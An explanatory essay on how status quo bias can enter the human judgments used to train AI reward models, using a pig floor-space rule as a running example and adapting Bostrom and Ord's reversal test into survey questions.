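# Detecting status quo bias in the human judgments used to train AI

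## How human values are collected to train AI, and where the existing state of affairs enters

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, such as which of two answers is better, how much a given harm worries people, or what rules a chatbot should follow. Asking people questions to learn what they value is called value elicitation. If respondents favour a law, a custom or a style of reply only because it already exists, the system will learn that preference and pass it on to its users. Researchers can look for evidence of the bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction, telling randomly chosen groups that different options are the existing one, varying the wording, or presenting real practices alongside invented ones. It is still an open question how much any of these designs proves, and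 whether a developer should then correct the answers.

### Collection formats

The most common format is the paired comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The stored choices are called preference data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that works this way. A visitor types a question, two unnamed language models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one before the site reveals which models they were. The site hides the names because visitors might otherwise favor a well-known brand. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes. Commercial developers use the format too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5, for example, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

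On a rating scale, labellers give a number instead of making a choice. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* distinguishes ratings of a single answer (say, 1 to 5) from graded comparisons, which run from "A much better" to "B much better". Some graded scales have five points, with a tie in the middle that a labeller with no view can choose. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no tie, so a labeller with no view was still recorded as preferring one answer.

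Public consultations ask people more directly how a model should behave. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the exercise, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later released a dataset of the criteria that participants scored and wrote. Each participant saw up to 20 invented user requests, one of which asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, they ranked four possible replies. They then scored six ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and score their own. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The company compared their rankings with it afterwards.

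A consultation can also put the rules themselves to a vote. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) came from an online exercise that invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" by voting on existing rules or adding new ones. Other researchers give participants no starting list of rules. PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, asked people to imagine instructing a language model and to describe, in their own words, the traits it should always show and the behaviour they did not want. The answers averaged 40 words, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than the product of long reflection.

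Opinion surveys ask about people's attitudes rather than particular AI replies. For its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Anthropic presents the results as a baseline of public opinion, but a developer could train on similar answers.

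Finally, in moral dilemmas, every option leaves someone worse off, and respondents say what the person facing the choice should do. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

### From choices to a reward

Answers like these cannot steer a language model until somebody turns them into a training signal. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer first fits a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer, and then uses its predictions to train the first. The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

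P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards, one number for each answer, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A's chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

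Nobody observes the rewards, so the developer infers them from people's choices. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number, which is its estimate of the reward. For each stored comparison, the training program uses the current estimates for the two answers to compute the probability of the choice the person made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the choice a probability of 90% and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. The program then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. The penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, which happens when A's estimated reward is about 0.85 (the logarithm of 70/30) higher than the other answer's.

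The reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so it also learns which features tend to win comparisons and uses them to score answers that no person has judged. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the best known of them, direct preference optimisation, is based on the same formula.

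Other formats must be converted first. A ranking of four replies, for example, becomes six pairs. Ratings can also be combined into a score in another way. To measure how well a reply fits the crowd's wishes, Hitzig and colleagues take each criterion the reply meets, multiply its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. Whichever method is used, the resulting number combines many influences. According to Lambert, these include helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the annotator's culture, the interface, and any preference encouraged by the framing of the comparison.

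### An example: floor space for pigs

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to handle questions about farm animals, and asks members of the public how much floor space the law should require for each farm pig. In the European Union, *Council Directive 2008/120/EC* (2008) already requires at least 0.65 square metres of unobstructed floor for each pig kept in a group and weighing more than 85 and up to 110 kilograms, and at least 1.00 square metre for each heavier pig. The EU's *Council Directive 91/630/EEC* (1991) had already set the 0.65 minimum, which applied to new buildings from 1994 and to all holdings from 1998. That minimum may soon change, because the European Commission has announced new welfare rules for pigs by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026).

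The developer could use any of the formats. An open question would ask how many square metres the minimum for a 100-kilogram pig should be. A paired comparison would show two draft replies from the assistant, one saying that the minimum should stay at 0.65 and the other that it should rise to 1.00. A rating item might ask how strongly the assistant should support a higher minimum, and a dilemma might describe a farmer who can give the pigs more room only by laying off a worker. The status quo, meaning the state of affairs that exists now or that respondents are told exists now, can enter any of these formats at four places.

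### Four entry points

The existing state of affairs can enter through the practice a question is about. The law today sets a minimum amount of space for pigs, and a respondent who knows the figure will probably judge every other figure as a departure from it. The same holds for many questions developers actually ask. Universal basic income, for example, would be a large change to the US welfare system. Hitzig and colleagues print criteria for a request about it, and under one of them the model should take seriously the possibility that such an income weakens the incentive to work. None of the printed criteria requires the model to examine how present welfare rules affect that incentive. This doesn't prove bias, since the user had asked only about basic income. But a question about a change encourages people to examine the change rather than the present system. Anthropic got a result that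 is similarly hard to interpret when it asked Americans how much AI involvement they wanted in their own jobs. Nearly half wanted none, even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable. Some may have thought about what they would lose, and others may simply have liked the job as it was.

The wording of a question can also introduce the existing state of affairs. "Should the minimum rise from 0.65 to 1.00 square metre?" presents the first figure as the starting point and the second as a demand, while "Should the minimum be 0.65 or 1.00 square metre?" gives neither figure that status. There is direct evidence that wording can change preference data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of short routes that a vehicle took across a map, with points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. In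 one experiment they changed only the question above the routes. In some settings, people's choices moved significantly towards the pattern the new question was meant to encourage, but in others there was no significant effect. The experiment did not concern the status quo, and its task was very different from judging animal welfare, but it supports the paper's view that judgments of this kind are survey measurements, which depend on the instrument as well as the person.

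A status quo can also enter through a default, which is the option that takes effect or the answer the survey records if the respondent does nothing. An online form might place its slider at 0.65 before anyone touches it, or count a skipped item as "no change". In the trolley case, the default is part of the story, because the trolley stays on its course unless the bystander acts. Milder defaults are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's consultation, writing a criterion was optional, so participants who wrote none left only scores on criteria the researchers had supplied. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these supplied criteria may have anchored the responses.

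Respondents also bring a status quo from their own experience. The EU directive lets member states keep stricter rules than the common minimum, so even a survey that mentions no existing figure may bring different figures to mind in different countries. Most people have no direct experience of pigpens, and may draw instead on the price of pork or a picture of a farm. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Familiarity may have calmed the daily users, but people who were less worried to begin with may also have been quicker to start using AI, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

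### Existing practice and existing model

So far the status quo has been a social practice, such as a law, a welfare system or a way of doing a job. The AI model's current behaviour can also be a status quo, and it may differ from the social one. For example, the law may set 0.65 square metres per pig while the assistant tells users that pigs should have 1.00. A respondent attached to the law will prefer a reply that defends 0.65, and a respondent attached to the assistant's current answer will prefer one that defends 1.00. Both favour something because it exists, but their votes cancel out. A developer looking for status quo bias therefore has to decide which status quo to test for before interpreting the votes.

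OpenAI says that one of the four replies to each request in its consultation came from GPT-4o, a model it had already built, and that the other three represented different opinions about the best answer. (Hitzig and colleagues instead describe the four as a random draw from replies written to simulate various viewpoints.) A regular ChatGPT user could find the GPT-4o reply familiar even without a label. The same is true of the French website, because hiding the models' names doesn't change the style of their replies.

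OpenAI then compared people's rankings with those of a reasoning model instructed to apply the existing Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. This fairly high agreement may well mean that people endorse the document's principles, but we would also expect it if some participants had grown used to assistants that behave this way. OpenAI also concedes that the comparison is weakened because the reasoning model had itself learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

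### What the fitted model cannot separate

Seventy of the 100 people in the earlier example chose answer A, which here is the reply that keeps the minimum at 0.65 square metres. Some of them weighed the pigs' comfort against the cost of rebuilding barns and the price of meat, and concluded that the present rule is about right. Others chose 0.65 because it is the rule. The stored record holds only the choice, and each choice adds to the penalty in the same way, so the fitted reward difference is 0.85 whether sixty of the seventy made a considered judgment or only six did. A larger sample would estimate the 70% more precisely, but would not show how many of those choices were considered.

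The mix of reasons still matters. If the Union raised the minimum to 1.00 square metre in 2027, people who had merely been attached to the old rule would tend to favour the new one, while people who had thought 0.65 struck the right balance would have no new reason to change their minds. The reward model would keep favouring 0.65, based on both groups' old answers, until somebody collected new ones.

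Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether the answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They warn that reward models may learn the effects of framing and other by-products of the questioning as if these were human values. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, rest on stable preferences. Their main test is whether a person answers consistently when the same question is repeated later or reworded. A person attached to an existing rule could easily pass this test, since the attachment may last for decades. To detect it, developers have to vary the status quo itself or ask about a change that the original question left out.

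## What status quo bias is and what only looks like it

Philosophers have offered two definitions of status quo bias, which differ over whether the bias is always a mistake.

### Two definitions

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Bostrom and Ord are interested in errors of ethical judgment, specifically wrongly judging one option better than another because it is the existing one. On this definition, status quo bias is always unreasonable.

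Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines the bias as a disposition "to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo". This definition does not require the preference to be irrational, and Nebel argues that in some cases it is not. "Because" here refers to what motivates the person. Their belief that an option is the status quo must explain at least part of their preference, but they need not be aware of its influence, and they may have other motives too.

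Some people would prefer a narrower definition that counts a preference as status quo bias only if the person holds it *merely* because the option is the status quo. Nebel thinks this would miss most of what psychologists have studied. People who learn that an option is the status quo still know other things about it, and they are probably moved by several thoughts connected with its being the status quo, such as that they would lose something by leaving it.

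Nebel also says that a preference probably came from status quo bias if it would disappear once the person learned that the preferred option is not the status quo, and probably didn't if it would survive. Suppose a respondent prefers a minimum of 0.65 square metres per pig to one of 1.00, and then learns that the law already requires 1.00. If she now prefers 1.00, her first answer depended on which figure she thought was the law. This is good evidence of the bias but not proof, because she might have changed her mind for another reason, such as inferring that legislators had learned something new about pigs.

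Experimenters can rarely make people forget what the law is, so they usually compare groups. Some respondents see a set of options with none marked as the current one, and others see the same set with one marked. If more people choose that option when it is marked, the mark changed some people's answers, but experimenters can't tell whose from the totals.

### Why an experiment cannot show the error

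Suppose an experiment showed, for every respondent, whether their answer depended on which option already existed. That would be nearly enough to diagnose status quo bias under Nebel's definition. Someone using Bostrom and Ord's definition would still have to judge whether the dependence was inappropriate, which can't be determined from the answers.

Most people would presumably say that Britain should drive on the left, and would say the right if Britain had always driven on the right. That is as strong a dependence on the status quo as any experiment could find, yet it is sensible, because switching sides is expensive and dangerous. Nebel cites an experiment in which people choosing the colour of a new car tended to prefer whichever colour the experimenters had arbitrarily made the status quo. The numerical results could be identical in the two cases, so calling one preference sensible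 and the other a mistake requires a view about what counts as a good reason.

Experimenters can still rule out particular reasons, for example by telling respondents that switching costs nothing. Bostrom and Ord admit that it is "hard to prove irrationality or bias", but they think that many careful studies together have ruled out enough innocent explanations to suggest that the bias is widespread. They may be right in general, but a developer can't infer from this whether a particular group of respondents had a good reason that nobody thought to rule out.

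### Related tendencies

Researchers often use the term loosely. *Status Quo Bias* (2026), a paper on surgery, traces surgeons' attachment to established techniques to loss aversion, the effort of learning new ones, professional investment and habit. Only some of these look like mistakes. *Systematically analysing the acceptability of pig farming systems* (2023) is closer to the pig-space example. One group of citizens judged alternative ways of housing pigs against a good reference system, and another group judged them against a poor one. The paper suggests that status quo bias made the alternatives less acceptable to both groups, but presents this as an assumption. Several tendencies could produce the same result.

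Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, regard it as a cause of status quo bias, and put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. Suppose a respondent thinks a new pig-space rule would bring benefits worth 100 points and drawbacks worth 60. If she counts both at face value, she will favour the change. If she counts the drawbacks double, because they are losses from where things stand, the total is 100 − 120 = −20 and she will oppose it. If the new rule were already in force, going back would mean losing the 100 to escape the 60, for a total of 60 − 200 = −140, so she would oppose that change too. But loss aversion can also affect choices in which nobody can keep the status quo, such as when someone whose job is ending chooses the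 next one.

The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand much more to give up an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. Kahneman and colleagues tell of an economist who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. When the price reached $200, he would neither sell his bottles nor buy another.

The best-known demonstration is in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989). Seventy-six students each received a coffee mug and filled in a short questionnaire. The experimenter then offered to swap each mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Students only had to hold up a piece of paper to trade, but 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug, and 90% kept the chocolate. A third group of 55 started with nothing and chose between the two, and 56% took the mug. So about 56 in every 100 mug owners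 would probably have picked a mug anyway, and roughly 33 more kept it because they already had it.

On Nebel's definition, this is good evidence of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord are more cautious and suggest that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, since it isn't irrational to keep something you have come to like. They don't accept this excuse for ethical judgments, because someone asked whether a policy is good should assess the policy rather than say whether they like it. The same reasoning applies to the pig-space question.

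Owning an object may not make people like it more. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which half of a class of 63 received pens. When everyone later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Yet the owners had not rated pens as more attractive. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly makes it painful to give the object up. A researcher who collected only ratings from that class would have missed the effect.

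Researchers also dispute whether loss aversion explains the mug results. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva show in *Caution and Reference Effects* (2024) that caution alone can produce the endowment effect. A cautious person who can't decide whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 will pay no more than $1 for it and accept no less than $2. They cite evidence that people who show the endowment effect are no more likely than others to turn down 50-50 bets, which is hard to explain if loss aversion causes both. They also report that the effect is weaker for familiar goods. The effect can also depend on the setting. In *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* (2022), Kanak participants in New Caledonia showed a strong effect in a Western-style exchange and none in an exchange that followed Kanak custom.

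Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. It usually favours the status quo, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. But when a law will expire unless parliament renews it, omission bias may lead a legislator to let it lapse, while status quo bias will lead them to vote for renewal.

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, offers a simpler explanation for much of this evidence. People stay where they are unless they have a motive to move, and when their preferences are vague, they often have none. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city if the swap took hardly any time or effort. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since someone who swaps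 one quarter for another loses nothing. Gal suggests a similar explanation for mugs. Any sum between about $3 and $7 might seem neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the mug, so an owner would refuse to sell and a buyer would refuse to buy at any price in that range.

The students with the coins probably had no attachment to them. In an earlier experiment that Gal describes, most participants did trade an object for an identical one when the experimenter added five cents. A recorded choice to keep something may therefore not reflect a preference. But inertia can't explain every case. Gal also cites a study in which people judged public policies more favourably when the researchers presented them as the status quo. Someone who merely lacks a motive to change has no reason to rate the existing policy higher.

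Preferring the familiar is also different from status quo bias. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) point out in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* that people tend to favour what they know and assume that it is safe. Someone who moves to a country with a different pig-space rule may still prefer the old one, which is familiar but no longer the status quo. Usually, though, the familiar option is also the status quo. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with much more reliable service than others. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their own arrangement first and only 5.7% preferred the other group's, although it cost 30% less. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their own first and 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better one. This looks like strong status quo bias, but the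 second group may just have got used to power cuts.

Finally, people may be defending their society. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* (2023) defines system justification as a tendency to believe that prevailing systems are fair and just. A respondent might defend her country's present rule on pig farms because she takes criticism of the farms as criticism of the country. She would not feel the same need to defend an identical rule abroad.

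People can demand more justification for a change without thinking the existing option is better. Blanchar and colleagues asked students about a degree requirement that would not affect them. Some read that the existing requirement was 32 credit hours and might rise to 38, and others read the reverse. On a nine-point scale of how much justification each option needed, the students gave the new requirement an average of 6.36 and the existing one 5.34. Yet they did not, on average, rate the existing requirement as better, so a developer who asked only which requirement was better would have missed the difference.

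### Good reasons for keeping things as they are

Even an impartial judge may want to keep an arrangement that is not the best available. The clearest reason is transition costs, the one-off costs of making a change. Nebel uses the example of the United States and the metric system, as do Bostrom and Ord. The metric system may well be better, but switching could cost more than it was worth. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, because a change is paid for once and its benefits may last indefinitely. If rebuilding a barn cost €100 per pig and the extra space brought benefits worth €10 per pig each year, the change would pay for itself in ten years.

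Uncertainty can be another reason to prefer the status quo. Nebel has only ever owned Apple computers, is more than satisfied with them, and sees no need to risk switching to a PC. But an unfamiliar option can also turn out better than expected. Bostrom and Ord therefore argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only when the possible losses, weighted by their probability, outweigh the possible gains.

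An experiment can separate dislike of uncertainty from attachment to the status quo. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, had 143 students choose between gambles that paid out according to the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour, and others held an unknown mixture. The students first chose without owning a gamble. They then received one and faced the same choices again. When students knew the mixture in both bags, or in neither, ownership made no significant difference. When they knew the mixture in only one, ownership made them 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble they held. Dislike of unknown odds can't explain this increase, since it had already influenced the first round of choices. The increase also appeared among students who owned the gamble with the unknown odds.

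People can also keep the status quo to save the effort of thinking. Nebel takes the same cycling route every time, though it may not be the shortest, because working out a new one for each trip would take too much effort. A survey respondent who knows little about pigs may decide to leave the rule alone for the same reason. That is sensible, but it makes her answer very weak evidence of how she values animal welfare.

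Other people's reliance on the present rules can also be a good reason to keep them. As long as everyone else drives on the left, each driver has an excellent reason to do the same. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move all British traffic to the right at no cost, changing the road signs and giving every driver vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament would then have no reason to prefer the left. The reason for keeping it was drivers' habits and the cost of changing them, and the genie removes both. Farmers also built barns on the understanding that 0.65 square metres would be legal. Most economists would ignore what the farmers have already spent, since it can't be recovered. But the farmers would have to pay for any rebuilding, and it may be unfair to impose that cost on people who followed the rules.

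All these reasons depend on what the status quo is, so they can change a person's answer in the same way an unthinking attachment would. Critics of status quo bias think some other considerations are not reasons at all, including the mere fact that something exists (existence bias) or has existed for a long time (longevity bias).

### Five people who would leave the rule alone

Suppose a developer tells survey respondents that the legal minimum space per pig is now 0.65 square metres and asks whether the law should raise it to 1.00. Five people answer "leave the pig-space rule as it is".

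Anna has weighed the pigs' comfort against the price of meat and thinks 0.65 square metres per pig is right. Bram would choose 1.00 if farmers were starting from scratch, but believes rebuilding the barns would cost more than the extra space is worth. Chiara grew up on a farm where each pig had about 0.65, and anything else looks odd to her. Dirk has no view and sees no reason to change anything. Elena resents criticism of her country's farms and would defend whatever figure was in the law.

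| Person | Answer if the law already required 1.00 | Biased on Nebel's definition? | Biased on Bostrom and Ord's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Lower it to 0.65 | No | No |
| Bram | Leave it at 1.00 | Yes, read literally | No, if the costs are as high as he thinks |
| Chiara | Lower it to 0.65 | No | No |
| Dirk | Leave it at 1.00 | Probably not | No |
| Elena | Leave it at 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

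Bram is the hardest to classify. The rebuilding costs exist only because 0.65 is the present rule, so he prefers that rule because it is the status quo. But Nebel also calls transition costs an uncontroversially good reason, and some people would hesitate to call Bram biased. Dirk's answer depends on the law as well, but he doesn't seem to have a preference, and both definitions require one. Chiara may be wrong to trust what she is used to, but she would make the same mistake if the law changed, so it isn't status quo bias. Elena's loyalty to her country isn't evidence about how much space a pig needs.

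If an experiment varied the existing rule, Bram, Dirk and Elena would all change their answers with it, although only Elena is biased under Bostrom and Ord's definition. Asking a follow-up question about what they would choose if the barns could be rebuilt for free could distinguish her from Bram. He would choose 1.00, while she would still defend 0.65.

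## The reversal test as a pair of survey questions

If a survey asks only whether pigs should have more space, people who want them to have less and people who want no change will both answer no. Also asking whether pigs should have less space separates the two groups. Bostrom and Ord proposed this kind of question for philosophical argument and called the method the reversal test. It needs some adapting to work in a questionnaire.

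### The argument

Bostrom and Ord consider a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some critics of cognitive enhancement think its overall consequences would be bad, because people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent more destructive weapons. If asked whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent, most of these critics would presumably say no. They would then have to hold that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

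The general test is to ask anyone who thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad overall consequences whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they think it would, they need to explain why no change to this quantity could improve matters. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning can be shown on a graph with space per pig on the horizontal axis and the overall goodness of the consequences on the vertical axis. The line slopes at most points, so a small step in the uphill direction makes things better. Steps in both directions lead downhill only at a peak, and there are usually few peaks. If nothing connects the present amount of space with the peaks, it is unlikely to be at one. Someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease is claiming that the present amount is at a peak, and should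 be able to explain why.

The argument depends heavily on the words "if nothing connects". A random figure would almost never be at a peak, but one that legislators chose after studying the evidence might well be close. Bostrom and Ord accept this. They say only that the burden of proof moves to whoever rejects both changes, and that this person can often meet it.

For example, they imagine a proposal to make everyone four inches taller. People could have a good reason to reject both this and making everyone shorter, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit the heights people have now and nobody would gain much from the change. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test in another way. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for parents to be "open to the unbidden", and he seems to think they already have too much influence over what their children are like.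 Someone who opposes a change but would welcome the opposite change isn't claiming that the present value is best.

The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and even wondered whether people already live too long. It then said it would not favour shorter lives, and that the present average was not ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. If it thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should have explained why.

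### Two questions and a follow-up

For the pig-space rule, a developer could tell respondents that the law requires at least 0.65 square metres for a 100-kilogram pig, and then ask:

- If the minimum rose to 0.75 square metres, would the overall consequences be better, worse or about the same?
- If the minimum fell to 0.55 square metres, would the overall consequences be better, worse or about the same?

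Anyone who answers "worse" twice would get a follow-up question: "What makes 0.65 better than either of the other figures?"

The first two questions are about consequences because the original test is. A respondent who thinks governments have no right to tell farmers how to build barns might expect good results from a higher minimum and still oppose it. The reversal test is of little use for assessing that kind of objection.

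Bostrom and Ord also warn that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Suppose each survey respondent has an ideal figure and thinks a rule is worse the further it is from that figure. A respondent whose ideal is 0.72 would reject a rise from the present 0.65 to 1.00, because 0.65 is only 0.07 from her ideal and 1.00 is 0.28 from it. She would also reject a cut to 0.30. She would seem attached to the present rule, even though she would prefer 0.75.

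If the present value is c and the two proposals are c + s and c − s, this kind of respondent rejects both whenever her ideal is within s/2 of c. With steps of 0.35, that includes everyone whose ideal is between 0.475 and 0.825. With steps of 0.10, it includes only those between 0.60 and 0.70. If people's ideals were spread evenly from 0.40 to 1.40, 35% would reject both large changes even with no status quo bias, but only 10% would reject both small ones.

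Very small steps are also a problem, because few people could say whether 0.66 would be better than 0.65, and the trouble of changing the law might outweigh any benefit from the extra hundredth. A developer could therefore randomly vary the size of the step between respondents. If the share who reject both changes falls steeply as the steps shrink, many of those people probably just had an ideal near the present figure. If the share hardly falls, they are attached to 0.65 itself or think that any change is not worth the trouble.

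The follow-up is the hardest part to score. A typical answer might be that more space would make pork more expensive and less space would hurt the pigs. That explains why there is a trade-off, but not why 0.65 is the right balance. The same respondent could have defended 0.80 in the same words if that had been the law. A better answer would identify what changes at about 0.65, for instance that pigs with less room can't all lie down at once and pigs with more gain little. Few members of the public know enough to make such a claim, whether or not it is true.

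The test would flag only some of the five people who wanted to leave the pig-space rule alone. Dirk, who has no view, would probably answer "about the same" or skip both questions, so the test would not flag him. The other four would answer "worse" to both. Bram would point to the cost of rebuilding barns, and a sensible scorer would accept that as a reason. Elena could offer only her loyalty, and the test would rightly flag her. Chiara would say that anything else looks odd, and the test would flag her too, although she is attached to what she grew up with, not to the law. A scorer may flag Anna's considered judgment by mistake if she explains it poorly, saying only that 0.65 "seems about right".

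The test can also miss people who are biased. Suppose a respondent thinks a higher minimum would bring benefits worth 100 points and drawbacks worth 40, and counts the drawbacks double because they are losses. The total is still 100 − 80 = 20, so she favours the change and passes. Favouring a change in one direction shows only that any attachment to the present figure was too weak to outweigh the advantages the respondent saw in it.

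### Counting the people who reject both

A developer might prefer to put the two questions to separate random groups, so that the first can't influence answers to the second. Suppose that 70% of one group oppose more space and 80% of the other oppose less. A typical 100 people would then have 70 + 80 = 150 objections, and since each person can object at most twice, at least 50 must object to both changes. At most 70 can, since only 70 object to more space.

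If a per cent oppose one change and b per cent oppose the other, the share opposing both is at least a + b − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The table shows the two extreme cases.

| Out of 100 people | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose both changes | 50 | 70 |
| Oppose only more space | 20 | 0 |
| Oppose only less space | 30 | 10 |
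| Oppose neither | 0 | 20 |

The true figure is probably nearer 50 than 70, because an overlap of 70 would require 20 people who object to neither change, and it is hard to see who they would be apart from people with no view. The limits are also subject to sampling error. With 500 people in each group, the lower limit has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Large majorities against both changes therefore guarantee a large overlap, but small majorities don't. If 45 people in 100 want more space, 45 want less and 10 are content with 0.65, then 55 oppose more and 55 oppose less. The present rule wins both votes because it is in the middle, although only 10 people think it is best. A reward model trained on the two comparisons would also score the present rule above both alternatives. A developer who saw only those scores might suspect widespread status quo bias in a sharply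 divided group.

Even with a guaranteed overlap of 50%, a developer can't tell which respondents are in it. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, distinguish biases that researchers can detect from a single answer, those they can detect only by comparing two answers from the same person, and those they usually measure by comparing groups. The paper puts status quo bias in the last category and argues that a group's results can't establish whether an individual member is irrational. A developer who wants to flag individual judgments therefore has to ask the same person both questions.

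Asking the same person both questions has a drawback, because people like to be consistent. Aczel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could swap a gamble with unknown odds for one with known odds, and then chose between the same kinds of gamble without already holding either. They made the same choice both times in 65% to 92% of cases. The effect of a wish for consistency on a reversal test is less clear. Someone who has just rejected more space for pigs because pork would cost more might accept less space to be consistent with that reason, or might reject it to be consistent in defending the current rule.

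The best design is probably to ask everyone both questions in random order. Each person's first answer cannot have been influenced by the other question, so the first answers can be compared as two separate groups. Each person's pair of answers also shows whether they reject both changes. If opposition to less space is much lower among people who have already answered the question about more space, the first question has affected answers to the second.

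### Reasons for rejecting both changes

The easiest way to meet the burden of proof is to show that some process has already pushed the quantity towards its best value. Bostrom and Ord discuss evolution as one such process. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to a local optimum, since natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or too small. But the argument works only if the trait does the same job now as it did in prehistory, the trade-offs have not changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. The argument fails for a sweet tooth, which was useful when calories were scarce but is harmful when sugary food is plentiful. Bostrom and Ord think it fails for intelligence too.

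Negotiation might have adjusted the figure of 0.65 square metres much as evolution adjusts a biological trait. If farmers push for a lower figure and animal welfare groups for a higher one, the result may be a reasonable compromise. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test may sometimes seem less persuasive on economic policy than on changes to human beings. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more practice thinking about changes to it. Another possible explanation is that pressure from both sides has already moved many policies towards a tolerable value.

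Still, negotiation, like evolution, may produce a result that serves the wrong goal. A compromise reflects how much power each side had, and the pigs had no power in this one. The compromise may also be out of date, because the 0.65 minimum goes back to 1991 and the balance of costs and benefits may have changed since. A respondent who says "experts and farmers worked this out" has given a relevant reason, but a developer would want to know whether she believes it about this rule or would say it about any rule.

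Some quantities are at a real local optimum because of what people value. Bostrom and Ord point out that if someone has exactly average welfare, making her either better or worse off will make society less equal. Similarly, a respondent might want her country to keep the same minimum as its neighbours so that farmers compete on equal terms. If they all now require 0.65, raising or lowering her country's minimum would make the competition unequal.

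Risk is harder to deal with. Someone can agree that a different value would be better and still oppose an attempt to reach it, because attempts can backfire. For example, a higher minimum might drive pig farming to countries with weaker rules, leaving pigs with less space.

A survey can allow for this objection by asking separately whether things would be better if every pig had 0.75 square metres and whether the government should try to bring that about. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second doesn't think that 0.65 is the best value, and the follow-up should ask what she expects to go wrong.

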